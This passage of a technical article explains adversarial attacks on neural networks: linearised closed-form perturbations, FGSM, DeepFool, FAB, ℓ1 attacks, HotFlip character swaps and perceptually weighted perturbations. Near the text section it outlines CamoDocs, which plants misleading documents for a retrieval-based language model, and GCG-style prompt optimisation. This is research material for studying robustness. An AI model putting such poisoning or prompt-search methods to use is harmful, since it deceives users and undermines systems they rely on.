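| ℓ∞ | (−0.111, 0.111, −0.111) | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.333 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.146, 0.049, −0.024) | 0.146 | 0.156 | 0.220 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.167, 0, 0) | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

All three perturbations lower the linearised margin by exactly 0.5. Each is the smallest in the norm it minimises and larger than necessary in the other two. The ℓ∞ solution changes the third coordinate as much as the first, although the third contributes only 0.056 of the drop and the first contributes 0.333. The ℓ2 solution changes the third coordinate a sixth as much as the first, in proportion to their gradients, and the ℓ1 solution does not change it.

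An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can lower the margin by at most 0.45, so the linearised problem has no solution within that budget. For ℓ2, the misprinted formula would give a perturbation of size 0.5, although 0.156 is enough, and a predicted margin of −1.10 instead of the correct value of zero.

### The fast gradient sign method

The most widely known use of the ℓ∞ formula is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. They take the negative of the training loss L as the objective, so g = −∇L and the two minus signs cancel:

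$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

The attacker runs the network forwards once and computes the gradient once by backpropagation, which training also uses. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a fast method so that they could generate perturbed images continually during training. The optimisation that Szegedy and colleagues had used was too slow for that.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. On the digits, with ε = 0.25, the error rate was 99.9% for a shallow linear classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, a type of deep network built from piecewise linear units. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87% of the photographs at ε = 0.1, which is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the preprocessed pixel values.

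For one simple model the formula involves no approximation at all. Logistic regression separates two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, by the sign of a linear score wᵀx + b. Its loss is ln(1 + exp(−y(wᵀx + b))), which always rises as y(wᵀx + b) falls. The attacker therefore maximises the loss by minimising a linear function, and FGSM does this exactly. The loss after the attack is

$$\ln\!\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^{\top}x+b))\big).$$

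(Goodfellow and colleagues' printed version also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which gives it the wrong sign when y = −1.) The attack moves every image's score towards the boundary by the same amount, ε‖w‖₁. Every image of a class also gets the same perturbation, because the gradient's sign depends only on w and y. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, it misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed at ε = 0.25. To a person, the perturbation doesn't look related to 3s or 7s.

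Deep networks are not linear, so FGSM is only as good as its linear approximation of the loss. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites error rates of about 63–69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The formula predicts a loss increase 16 times larger at 32/255 than at 2/255, but the error rate hardly changed. One likely reason is curvature, since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

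The survey also mentions the ℓ₂ version of the attack, which moves along the normalised gradient of the loss. Kurakin and colleagues called it the "Fast Gradient L₂" method.

### Why many tiny changes add up

FGSM raises the linearised loss by ε‖g‖₁, a sum with one term per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about a weighted sum therefore also applies to deep networks, with the gradient in place of the weights, to the extent that the linear approximation holds.

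If an attacker changes every pixel by ε but chooses each sign at random, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖g‖₂. When the gradient has equal magnitude on all n pixels, ‖g‖₁ is √n times ‖g‖₂, so on a 28 × 28 image FGSM has 28 times the effect of typical random noise with the same ℓ∞ norm. The advantage is smaller for real gradients, which are uneven, and for inputs with few coordinates. In the three-coordinate example, the ratio is only 4.5 to 3.2.

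How quickly ‖g‖₁ grows with the number of pixels, n, depends on how the size of the individual gradients changes with n. Goodfellow and colleagues treated the average weight as fixed, so the effect grows in proportion to n. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) argue that this overstates the growth. Before training, engineers usually set a network's weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit, so that signals don't grow or shrink too much through the layers. A typical weight on n inputs therefore has a size of about 1/√n, and adding n such terms gives an effect of about εn/√n = ε√n.

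For a single unit with weights of ±1/√n and ε = 0.01, the attack changes the output by 0.28 on a 28 × 28 image. Doubling the height and width quadruples the number of pixels but only doubles the change, to 0.56.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √n rule for a broad class of untrained networks and find that the layout of the layers hardly matters. The rule also holds for other norms if the perturbation budget grows with image size as ε_p = ε∞n^(1/p), which keeps the typical change per pixel constant. The proof relies on random weights, so it doesn't cover trained networks, which are the ones people attack.

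They therefore tested the rule on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a separate network for each size and each strength of adversarial training. As the images got larger, the average ‖g‖₁ grew in proportion to √n and the networks became more vulnerable, but their accuracy on clean images stayed about the same. The largest images had 64 times as many pixels as the originals, so the rule predicts roughly an eightfold increase in ‖g‖₁.

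Copying pixels adds no information, so the increase can't come from the images being harder to classify. A network could avoid it by averaging the copies, because each pixel's gradient would then shrink in proportion to 1/n and ‖g‖₁ would stay constant. Networks didn't learn to do this with ordinary training. Stronger adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it, though by then accuracy had begun to fall. The growth with image size therefore seems to come from how people build and train networks, and it isn't inevitable.

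### Several classes: one step of DeepFool

The highest-scoring rival, which the margin uses, is not always the easiest class to reach, because another class may have a lower score but a gap that closes faster. For linear scores, the solution is to apply the smallest-perturbation formula to each rival separately and keep the shortest result. With c as the original class, the attacker chooses

$$k^{*} = \arg\min_{k\neq c}\; \frac{f_c(x)-f_k(x)}{\|\nabla f_c(x)-\nabla f_k(x)\|_q}$$

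and moves just far enough to close the gap to class k*. The numerator is the difference in scores, the denominator measures how fast the attacker can reduce it, and the ratio is the distance to that class's boundary.

This is a single step of the DeepFool attack (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). If every score is linear in the input, one step gives the smallest perturbation exactly, because the region labelled c has flat sides and the shortest way out is through the nearest one. For a real network, DeepFool repeats the step from each new point until the label changes, then lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. The ℓp version of the step divides by the dual norm to the power q, which agrees with the corrected formula above.

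The nearest boundary can depend on the norm. Suppose a network labels an image "cat" and ranks "fox" second and "dog" third. The gap to fox is 0.5, with gradient (3, −1, 0.5) from the earlier example. The gap to dog is 0.6, with gradient (2, 2, −2).

| Boundary | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat/fox | 0.111 | 0.156 | 0.167 |
| cat/dog | 0.100 | 0.173 | 0.300 |

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the nearest wrong answer is "dog", although "fox" has the higher score. The gap to dog depends equally on all three coordinates, so an attack that moves all of them is effective at closing it. The gap to fox depends mostly on the first coordinate, and fox is nearer in the other two norms. An attacker who considered only the margin would aim for fox under all three norms and need an ℓ∞ budget about 11% larger than necessary. Balda and colleagues' robustness ratio has the same weakness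 because its numerator is the margin.

### Margin or training loss?

FGSM follows the training loss and DeepFool follows gaps between scores, so the two can point in different directions even under the same norm. The reason lies in how the loss combines the rival classes. Let zₖ be a class's raw score (its *logit*), which the network's final step converts into a probability pₖ. The usual training loss, *cross-entropy*, is −ln p_c. With its negative as the objective, the gradient is

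$$g = \sum_{k\neq c} p_k\,\nabla(z_c - z_k).$$

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives a version of this expression. It averages over all the rival classes, giving more weight to those to which the network assigns higher probability. The margin, computed on the raw scores, uses only the rival with the highest score. With two classes there is only one rival, and the gradients differ by a positive factor that cancels in the closed-form solution for a fixed budget. The choice between them therefore matters only with more than two classes, where it can make a large difference.

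If the scores in the cat example are raw scores, the network gives fox a probability of 0.28 and dog 0.25. The cross-entropy gradient is then

$$0.28\,(3,-1,0.5)+0.25\,(2,2,-2)\approx(1.35,\;0.23,\;-0.37).$$

An ℓ∞ attack on the loss therefore uses the signs (−, −, +), while an attack on the margin uses (−, +, −). The loss attack is better here because it reaches the dog boundary at a budget of 0.100, while the margin attack needs 0.111 to reach the fox boundary.

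Changing one sign, so that the gradient of the gap to dog is (−2, 2, −2), reverses the outcome. Closing the gaps to fox and dog now requires moving the first coordinate in opposite directions. The weighted sum becomes about (0.34, 0.23, −0.37), with the same signs as before, but a step along those signs closes both gaps slowly, and the attacker needs a budget of 0.30 to change the label. Aiming at fox alone would still take 0.111, and dog alone 0.100. Cross-entropy works poorly here because its gradient combines the directions toward both rivals, when reaching either would be enough.

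When one rival is far more probable than the rest, its term dominates the sum and the two objectives give nearly the same direction. If the network is very confident, though, every pₖ in the sum is close to zero. This wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic, because FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, but a computer rounds sufficiently small numbers to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens to a rival's probability when its raw score is about 100 below the top score, and smaller gaps can also cause rounding errors. If the whole gradient becomes zero, so does the FGSM perturbation, and the network looks robust even though the attack never changed the input.

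Yu and colleagues compare the objectives in attacks of 100 steps, so their results are only indirect evidence about a single step. At 8/255, the margin gave the stronger attack on 12 of 15 defended CIFAR-10 networks. On 11 of those, robust accuracy was 0.8 to 2.7 points lower than with cross-entropy. On the twelfth, robust accuracy appeared to be 79% with cross-entropy but only 40% with the margin. Cross-entropy did slightly better on the other three CIFAR-10 networks and on all five handwritten-digit networks, so neither objective is always better.

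Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of cross-entropy to rounding errors, so they rescale the raw scores before computing the loss to give the gap between the top two classes a suitable size. Rescaling matched or beat plain cross-entropy on every network they tested, and it brought robust accuracy down to 40% on the network with the 79% figure. But rescaling also changes the probabilities, and with them the weight each rival class gets in the sum, so some of the improvement may come from a better direction rather than more accurate arithmetic. Repeating the plain cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two explanations.

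## What happens with other constraints, outputs and inputs?

The closed-form perturbation can push a pixel value below 0 (black) or above 1 (white). Attackers usually clip these values, setting those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. Whether the clipped perturbation is still optimal depends on the norm.

### Keeping pixels in range

Under an ℓ∞ budget, pixel i can rise by at most min(ε, 1 − xᵢ) and fall by at most min(ε, xᵢ), whatever the attacker does to other pixels. To optimise the linearised objective, the attacker therefore still moves each pixel as far as possible in the direction −sign(gᵢ). Clipping the FGSM perturbation to keep pixels in [0, 1] gives the same result.

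Under an ℓ2 or ℓ1 constraint, however, the pixels share a budget, and clipping leaves part of it unused. Take the earlier gradient g = (3, −1, 0.5) and suppose the three pixel values are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.9. The attacker wants to darken the first pixel because it has the steepest gradient, but its value can fall by only 0.05 before it reaches 0. The table uses the budgets that would lower the linearised margin by 0.5 if pixel values had no limits.

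| Budget | Drop after clipping | Largest possible drop |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.111 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| ℓ2, 0.156 | 0.211 | 0.315 |
| ℓ1, 0.167 | 0.150 | 0.267 |

Under an ℓ2 constraint, the attacker gets the largest drop by clipping a scaled-up −g, with the scale chosen so that the clipped vector's ℓ2 norm equals the budget. Here that gives (−0.05, 0.132, −0.066).

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, derive the exact step for ℓ1. The attacker sorts the pixels by |gᵢ|, steepest first, and moves each one to 0 or 1 until the budget runs out, with the last pixel getting whatever is left. (The printed proposition sorts the pixels in the opposite order, but the proof uses the right one.) In the example, the first pixel uses 0.05 of the budget and the second uses the remaining 0.117. No other allocation does better, because this one always uses the budget on the steepest pixel that still has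 room to move.

The usual ℓ1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, so the formula without limits would change a single value by 12 on a scale from 0 to 1. In random images with uniformly distributed pixel values, a value can move by only 0.5 on average. Croce and Hein calculate that the exact step then changes about 24.7 values, slightly more than twice the budget. The pixel range matters much less for the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is only 0.009 per value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image.

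Multi-step attacks face a similar problem whenever they return to the allowed set. Suppose an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 0.6 would raise two pixels by 0.9 and 0.5, but the first can rise by only 0.2. The standard ℓ1 projection subtracts the same amount from each change so that the total fits the budget, which gives (0.5, 0.1). Clipping then reduces this to (0.2, 0.1) and leaves half the budget unused. The exact projection accounts for the pixel limits when computing how much to subtract, which gives (0.2, 0.4).

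In Croce and Hein's simulations, projecting and then clipping left the perturbation far inside the budget when each step changed fewer than about 50 values. SLIDE, an earlier ℓ1 attack, changes 31 values per step. Croce and Hein's attack, ℓ1-APGD, uses the exact projection and beat all its competitors on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 networks when each white-box search had about 100 steps. On one network trained against ℓ2 attacks, it reduced robust accuracy to 27.1%, compared with 32.3% for SLIDE. The projection accounts for only part of this advantage, since ℓ1-APGD also adapts its step size and the number of values it changes. Putting the exact projection into the older attacks improved them slightly.

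An attacker looking for the smallest perturbation can't rely on clipping even under ℓ∞. In the example, the clipped perturbation lowers the margin by 0.317 and stops short of the boundary. The FAB attack, which Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, introduced, instead finds the nearest point that is both on the linearised boundary and within the pixel range. Under ℓ∞, the first pixel falls by 0.05, and the other two have to supply the remaining drop of 0.35, so each moves by 0.233. The smallest perturbation is about twice as large as the formula without limits predicts:

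| Norm | Smallest size without limits | Smallest size within the pixel range |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.111 | 0.233 |
| ℓ2 | 0.156 | 0.317 |
| ℓ1 | 0.167 | 0.400 |

No single formula covers every case, but a computer can find the answer in about the time it takes to sort the pixels. As the perturbation grows, pixels reach their limits in an order the attacker can work out beforehand, and the calculation between one limit and the next is simple. If moving every pixel to its limit still doesn't reach the boundary, FAB moves to the corner of the pixel range closest to the boundary.

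DeepFool projects the image onto the boundary and then clips it. Nothing keeps the result close to the original image as these steps repeat. FAB projects both the current image and the original onto the same linearised boundary and moves to a weighted average of the two projections.

### Changing only a few pixels

A colour pixel has three values, so an ℓ1 attack that changes one value might alter only its red component. Letting the attacker change one whole pixel requires a different constraint. Balda and colleagues divide the coordinates into groups (here, the three colour values of each pixel) and let the attacker change a single group, with no value in it moving by more than ε.

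The solution takes two steps. For any given group, the ℓ∞ formula gives the best perturbation, −ε sign(gᵢ) on each coordinate in the group, which lowers the linearised objective by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i\in\text{group}} |g_i|.$$

The attacker then chooses the group with the largest sum. If one pixel has the gradient (3, −1, 0.5) and another has (2, 2, −2), the sums of absolute values are 4.5 and 6. The second pixel is the better target, even though the first has the steepest coordinate. If a step of ε would take a value outside the pixel range, the attacker has to replace ε in that term with the distance to the limit.

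The same reasoning solves the problem for k pixels, because the contributions add up and the attacker can choose the k pixels with the largest sums. Balda and colleagues instead change one group at a time and recompute the gradient after each change, which takes more computation but corrects some of the linearisation error.

Restricting the number of pixels forces an attacker to make large changes. An ℓ1 budget allows large changes without requiring them. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much ℓ1 attacks depend on large changes by keeping the ℓ1 budget fixed and capping the change to any single value. They ran three attacks on six combinations of dataset and ordinarily trained network, and for each of the 18 settings they looked for the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate.

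That cap was never above 32/255. In one ImageNet setting it was only 4/255, and the success rate fell from 89.0% to 85.0%. The attack's budget there was 20, so using all of it under that cap means changing at least 1,275 values. The size of the caps is more informative than the paper's headline figure, a median of 97% of success retained, because the researchers chose each cap so that at least 95% would be retained.

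The linear formula helps to explain this result. Spreading the budget over more pixels means using some with flatter gradients, but this weakens the attack only slightly if many pixels have gradients nearly as steep as the steepest one. Networks trained to resist attacks gave less uniform results. On two networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ1-APGD needed large changes and lost more than 5% of its success under every cap. This is plausible, since such training makes a network better at withstanding small changes to all pixels at once.

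Shirian and colleagues also show that clipping a finished perturbation can make an attack much less successful. When they clipped ℓ1 perturbations for a CIFAR-10 network to 16/255, the success rate of ℓ1-APGD was 46.7%, compared with 92.2% when the limit was applied throughout the attack. For FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, the figures were 3.8% and 91.9%. FMN's perturbations end just across the decision boundary, so clipping almost any of them probably moves the image back to the original side.

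These success rates depend on how well each search works. On one ImageNet network, adding a cap of 32/255 raised the success rate of ℓ1-APGD from 63.5% to 78.8%. A tighter constraint can't make a perfect attack stronger, so the search without a cap must have missed successful perturbations. The capped perturbations also had lower LPIPS distances in the ImageNet comparisons, but the researchers ran no test with people and do not claim that the changes are invisible.

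### Networks that output an image

Some networks produce numbers instead of choosing a class. A colourisation network, for example, turns a greyscale photograph into a colour one. There is no label to change, so the attacker tries to make the output as wrong as possible. If y is the correct output, the attacker minimises J(δ) = −‖y − f(x+δ)‖₂², the negative squared error.

Let A be the network's *Jacobian*, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives how fast output i changes as input j changes. The gradient of the objective is then

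$$g = 2A^{\top}(y - f(x)).$$

The attacker often doesn't know y. For example, nobody may have recorded the true colours of an old photograph. Balda and colleagues therefore assume that the network is accurate and use its own output f(x) in place of y. This makes the squared error zero at the original image. Since the squared error can't be negative, this is a minimum, where the gradient is also zero, so the linearised objective gives the attacker no direction to follow.

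The way out is to linearise the network's output instead of the error. If f(x+δ) is approximately f(x) + Aδ, the squared error is approximately ‖Aδ‖₂², and the problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta}\;\|A\delta\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

For an ℓ2 constraint, the best perturbation is ±ε times the top right singular vector of A, the unit-length input direction that A stretches the most. Both signs work equally well because reversing δ doesn't change ‖Aδ‖.

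For ℓ1, the solution comes from the columns of A, which describe the effect of each input on the whole output. With aₖ for column k, Aδ is the sum of the terms δₖaₖ. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

$$\|A\delta\|_2 \le \sum_k |\delta_k|\,\|a_k\|_2 \le \varepsilon \max_k \|a_k\|_2.$$

The attacker reaches this limit by spending the whole budget on the input with the longest column.

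The ℓ∞ case is much harder. The best perturbation is again at a corner of the cube, with every input changed by ε or −ε, but the inputs no longer contribute independently. Two columns may reinforce each other or cancel, depending on their signs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations of signs. The problem is NP-hard, so Balda and colleagues approximate the solution with a *greedy* method, which chooses one sign at a time and never changes it. They sort the columns from longest to shortest, give the first a plus sign, and give each later column the sign that makes it point in broadly the same direction as the sum so far.

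This can go wrong, for example, in a network with two outputs and three inputs whose Jacobian has the columns (8, 0), (1, 6) and (4, −4).

| Budget | Perturbation | Change in output, ‖Aδ‖₂ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, best | ε(0.83, −0.09, 0.55) | 9.17ε |
| ℓ1, best | ε(1, 0, 0) | 8ε |
| ℓ∞, best | ε(1, −1, 1) | 14.87ε |
| ℓ∞, greedy | ε(1, 1, 1) | 13.15ε |

The greedy method gives the second column a plus sign because that column points very slightly in the same direction as the first. The second column then conflicts with the third, and the result is 12% below the best possible. Balda and colleagues give no upper bound on this loss.

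Storing the Jacobian is another difficulty. For a network that takes in and produces a colour image of 680 × 480 pixels, it has nearly a trillion entries. Balda and colleagues' alternative is to compute the gradient of the squared error at a random point close to the original image, where it is generally not zero, and then apply the usual closed-form solution. (The paper's summary table swaps the solutions under a norm budget, listing the singular vector beside the linear problem and the gradient formula beside the quadratic one.)

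The attacks were tested on a colourisation network and on *autoencoders*, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder for handwritten digits removed random noise from its input but not perturbations computed with the greedy method. Another, for CIFAR-10 photographs, withstood changes to a single pixel, though changing 100 well-chosen pixels did much more damage than changing 100 random ones. The colourisation network was very sensitive to perturbations, but repeated linearisation accounted for much of the damage. It lowered the quality of the output by more than 10 decibels, at least a tenfold increase in squared error. Each of these measurements is an average over only 20 images.

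### When the second-order term takes over

The gradient also vanishes in classification when the model's own output serves as the label. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) train a network to give nearly the same probabilities for an image and a slightly perturbed copy. They choose the perturbation that changes the probabilities most, measured by a divergence D(δ) between the clean and perturbed outputs. Neither step requires the true label, so the method can also learn from unlabelled images.

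D is zero when δ = 0 and never negative, so its gradient at the original image is always zero. FGSM avoids this because it compares the output with a definite label. Even a network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 has a nonzero loss, so FGSM has a nonzero gradient to follow.

With the first-order term gone, the second-order term of the Taylor expansion determines the best direction:

$$D(\delta) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,$$

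where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of D at δ = 0. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, scaled to length ε. The regression problem has the same form. For the squared error with y = f(x), H is 2AᵀA, and its leading eigenvector is the top right singular vector of A.

*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), an earlier paper on the method, notes that computing the eigenvectors directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs. It uses *power iteration* instead. The computer starts with a random direction d, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to unit length and repeats. Each multiplication strengthens the part of d that lies along the leading eigenvector relative to the rest. There is no need to store H either, because for a small number ξ

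$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla D(\xi d) - \nabla D(0)}{\xi} = \frac{\nabla D(\xi d)}{\xi}.$$

One multiplication therefore requires one gradient, computed a short distance from the original image. Balda and colleagues' random starting point has much the same effect, because close to the original image, the gradient of their squared error at a random point r is about 2AᵀAr, which is one step of power iteration.

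In practice, people often stop after one step. *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training* (2020) cites Miyato's group as finding that one step was enough. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) claims that one step effectively aligns the perturbation with the leading eigenvector. How closely it aligns depends on the eigenvalues. In the example with two outputs, the two largest eigenvalues of AᵀA are 84.1 and 48.9, so one step amplifies the leading direction only 1.7 times as much as the next, and five steps amplify it about 15 times as much. One step may be enough to train a network well without finding anything close to the worst perturbation.

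The second-order approximation also doesn't determine the perturbation's sign, since δ and −δ give the same value of δᵀHδ. The real divergence can differ between them, so *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) recommends computing it for both and keeping the perturbation with the larger value. The approximation still requires a small perturbation, which *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training* argues prevents the method from finding more damaging examples further away.

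### Swapping characters in a text

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only change a letter such as "d" by replacing it with a different character, such as "P". A character-level classifier receives each character as a *one-hot vector*, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, in which the entry for that character is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing character a with character b changes the entry for a from 1 to 0 and the entry for b from 0 to 1.

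Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient to estimate what each swap would do. With L for the training loss and xⱼ for the one-hot vector at position j, the estimated increase in loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j^{(a)}}.$$

The linearised problem again has an explicit solution, found by computing this number for every position and replacement and taking the largest. Like FGSM, this takes one forward and one backward run of the model, whereas trying every swap on a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 would take 13,800 forward runs.

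HotFlip treats an insertion or a deletion as a series of swaps, because every later character in the word shifts by one place. To combine several changes, it uses *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising sequences of changes at each step. It computes a new gradient for each modified text and adds up the estimates along the sequence.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a network that sorts news stories into four topics. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the network's answer from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. When allowed to change up to 10% of a story's characters, beam search fooled the network on more than 90% of the stories, even if the wrong answer needed at least 90% confidence. Greedy search, which keeps only one sequence, did worse. People's median accuracy at naming the topic fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%, so the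 changes rarely hid the topic, though a reader would easily notice many of them.

A swap is a large step for a linear approximation. The gradient describes the effect of moving an entry slightly away from 0 or 1, while a swap moves two entries across their whole range. The network has also never processed the inputs in between, since no text contains a character that is half "d" and half "P". Ebrahimi and colleagues found that one change can move a word a long way in the network's internal representation. After "local" became "loral", the nearest word was "moral", and "local" was no longer among the closest matches.

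Later attacks therefore use the gradient to shortlist replacements, then run the model to choose among them. *CamoDocs* (2026) plants misleading documents for a language model that looks up information before it answers. The model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or word fragments, and represents each token as a vector called an *embedding*. The attack estimates the effect of replacing one token with another by multiplying the gradient by the difference between their embeddings. It keeps the highest-scoring candidates, discards those that make the text less coherent, and computes the exact loss only for those that remain.

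*ADAPT* (2026), which searches for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model, measured how reliable such a shortlist is. It examined the gradient estimate in GCG, a widely used method for optimising prompts one token at a time. Many of the candidates the estimate suggested were only marginally better than would otherwise be expected, but the highest-ranked tokens occasionally included exceptionally good ones. An attacker who tests enough candidates can therefore still gain from a noisy estimate.

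Replacing whole words is harder because the new word may change the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier of film reviews, requiring each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and leaving common function words unchanged. With one or two replacements per review, they succeeded on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

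## How can perturbations be fitted to what people see, hear and read?

Norms don't account for texture or how changes are arranged, so an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed can replace them with a constraint that matches perception more closely. The linearised objective stays the same, and for several of these constraints the best perturbation still has an explicit formula.

### What makes a change hard to notice

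Psychologists call the smallest change that people can detect the *just noticeable difference*. It depends on what is already there. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features*, give the classical approximation, a generalised form of Weber's law:

$$\text{JND}(X) = kX + X_0.$$

Here X is the strength of the signal, k depends on the kind of stimulus, and X₀ is a small term that matters only when the signal is weak. With k = 0.02 and X₀ = 0.1, a light of brightness 10 has to change by 0.3 before anyone notices, and a light of brightness 100 has to change by 2.1. The law concerns physical light, but stored pixel values already use a scale that compensates for much of the effect, so an attacker gains less from bright regions than the formula suggests.

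Texture usually helps more to hide a perturbation, because its own variation *masks* added noise. People see medium-sized patterns best and need more contrast to notice very fine ones, though what counts as fine depends on the viewing distance. Equal changes to the red, green and blue values of a pixel also do not look equally large.

### A threshold for each pixel

Suppose someone has estimated, for each pixel i, the largest change tᵢ that people overlook. The attacker then minimises gᵀδ subject to |δᵢ| ≤ tᵢ. The pixels don't share a budget, so each one moves by its full threshold against its gradient:

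$$\delta_i = -t_i\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i), \qquad \text{drop} = \sum_i t_i|g_i|.$$

FGSM is the special case in which all thresholds are equal.

If the first pixel lies in a smooth region and the other two in texture, their thresholds might be t = (0.05, 0.2, 0.2). For the earlier gradient g = (3, −1, 0.5), the best perturbation within these thresholds is (−0.05, 0.2, −0.2), which lowers the linearised margin by 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.45. A uniform budget of 0.1 gives the same drop but changes the first pixel by twice its threshold. If the margin is 0.5, neither attack succeeds. Scaling the first perturbation up by about 11% would reach the boundary, but every pixel would then exceed its threshold. Under the linear approximation, an unnoticed attack exists only if Σ tᵢ|gᵢ| is larger than J(0).

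The hard part is finding the thresholds. Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, run a standard edge detector over the image and make each threshold proportional to the detector's response. Smooth areas get thresholds near zero, and edges get the largest ones. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, measure how much the pixels vary horizontally and vertically and keep the smaller of the two figures. A pixel on the side of a building varies a lot across the edge but hardly at all along it, so their method counts it as sensitive. They cite research that people notice changes on edges more than changes in texture. The two methods therefore give opposite advice about a straight vertical edge. (On a diagonal edge, pixels vary in both directions, and Dutta and Zhang's measure mistakes the edge for texture.)

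Even accurate thresholds for single pixels may be too high when every pixel changes at once. The eye combines faint signals across an area, so a viewer can notice a pattern made entirely of changes too small to see individually.

### Colour distance

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, note that distance between RGB values correlates only weakly with how different two colours look. Other colour spaces do better, such as CIELAB, which has one coordinate for lightness and two for colour, arranged so that the straight-line distance between two points roughly matches the perceived difference. Bassett and colleagues illustrate the mismatch between RGB distance and perceived difference with a pure blue background, where shifting a single RGB channel by 0.2 produces a CIELAB distance of about 3, 17 or 77, depending on the channel.

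Their attack lets each pixel move by at most α in CIELAB. Each pixel now has three coordinates and its own ℓ2 budget, so the ℓ2 formula applies one pixel at a time. With gᵢ for the pixel's three-part gradient and wᵢ for the edge detector's response, the solution is

$$\delta_i = -\alpha\,w_i\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2}.$$

The paper poses the problem as a minimisation but prints a plus sign, which fits a maximisation. Backpropagating through the conversion from CIELAB to RGB gives gᵢ. That conversion is nonlinear, so the linear approximation now has to cover both the conversion and the network.

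Bassett and colleagues tested the attack against the Inception v3 classifier on 100 photographs, with five steps per image. With the colour constraint alone, the classifier mislabelled every photograph, as it did with FGSM. Adding the edge weights lowered the success rate to 91%. They judged visibility with a network that predicts how people rate a picture's quality, instead of running a study with people.

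In another experiment, disguising face-swapped video frames with α = 10 reduced a detector's average precision from 0.982 to 0.37. An α of 10 is a large colour change. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a rule of thumb for CIEDE2000, a later refinement of CIELAB distance: differences below 1 are invisible, those between 1 and 2 are visible on close examination, and those between 2 and 10 are visible at a glance. The attack therefore relies on texture at strong edges to hide colour changes that would be obvious on a plain wall.

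*Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) replaces the ℓ2 norm in an attack by Carlini and Wagner with CIEDE2000 itself. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that this allowed perturbations with larger RGB norms to remain imperceptible. CIEDE2000 is not a plain distance in any colour space, so the perturbation no longer has a closed form and the attacker has to search for it step by step.

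### Frequencies in pictures and sound

An attacker can also write a perturbation as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. If the matrix B converts pixels to patterns and preserves lengths and angles, then gᵀδ = (Bg)ᵀ(Bδ), so the threshold formula works for patterns as it does for pixels. The attacker computes the gradient for each pattern and changes that pattern by its own threshold. A threshold of zero excludes a pattern, so the attacker can confine the perturbation to fine detail by setting the thresholds for coarse patterns to zero. Clipping the finished image to the pixel range can reintroduce some of the excluded patterns.

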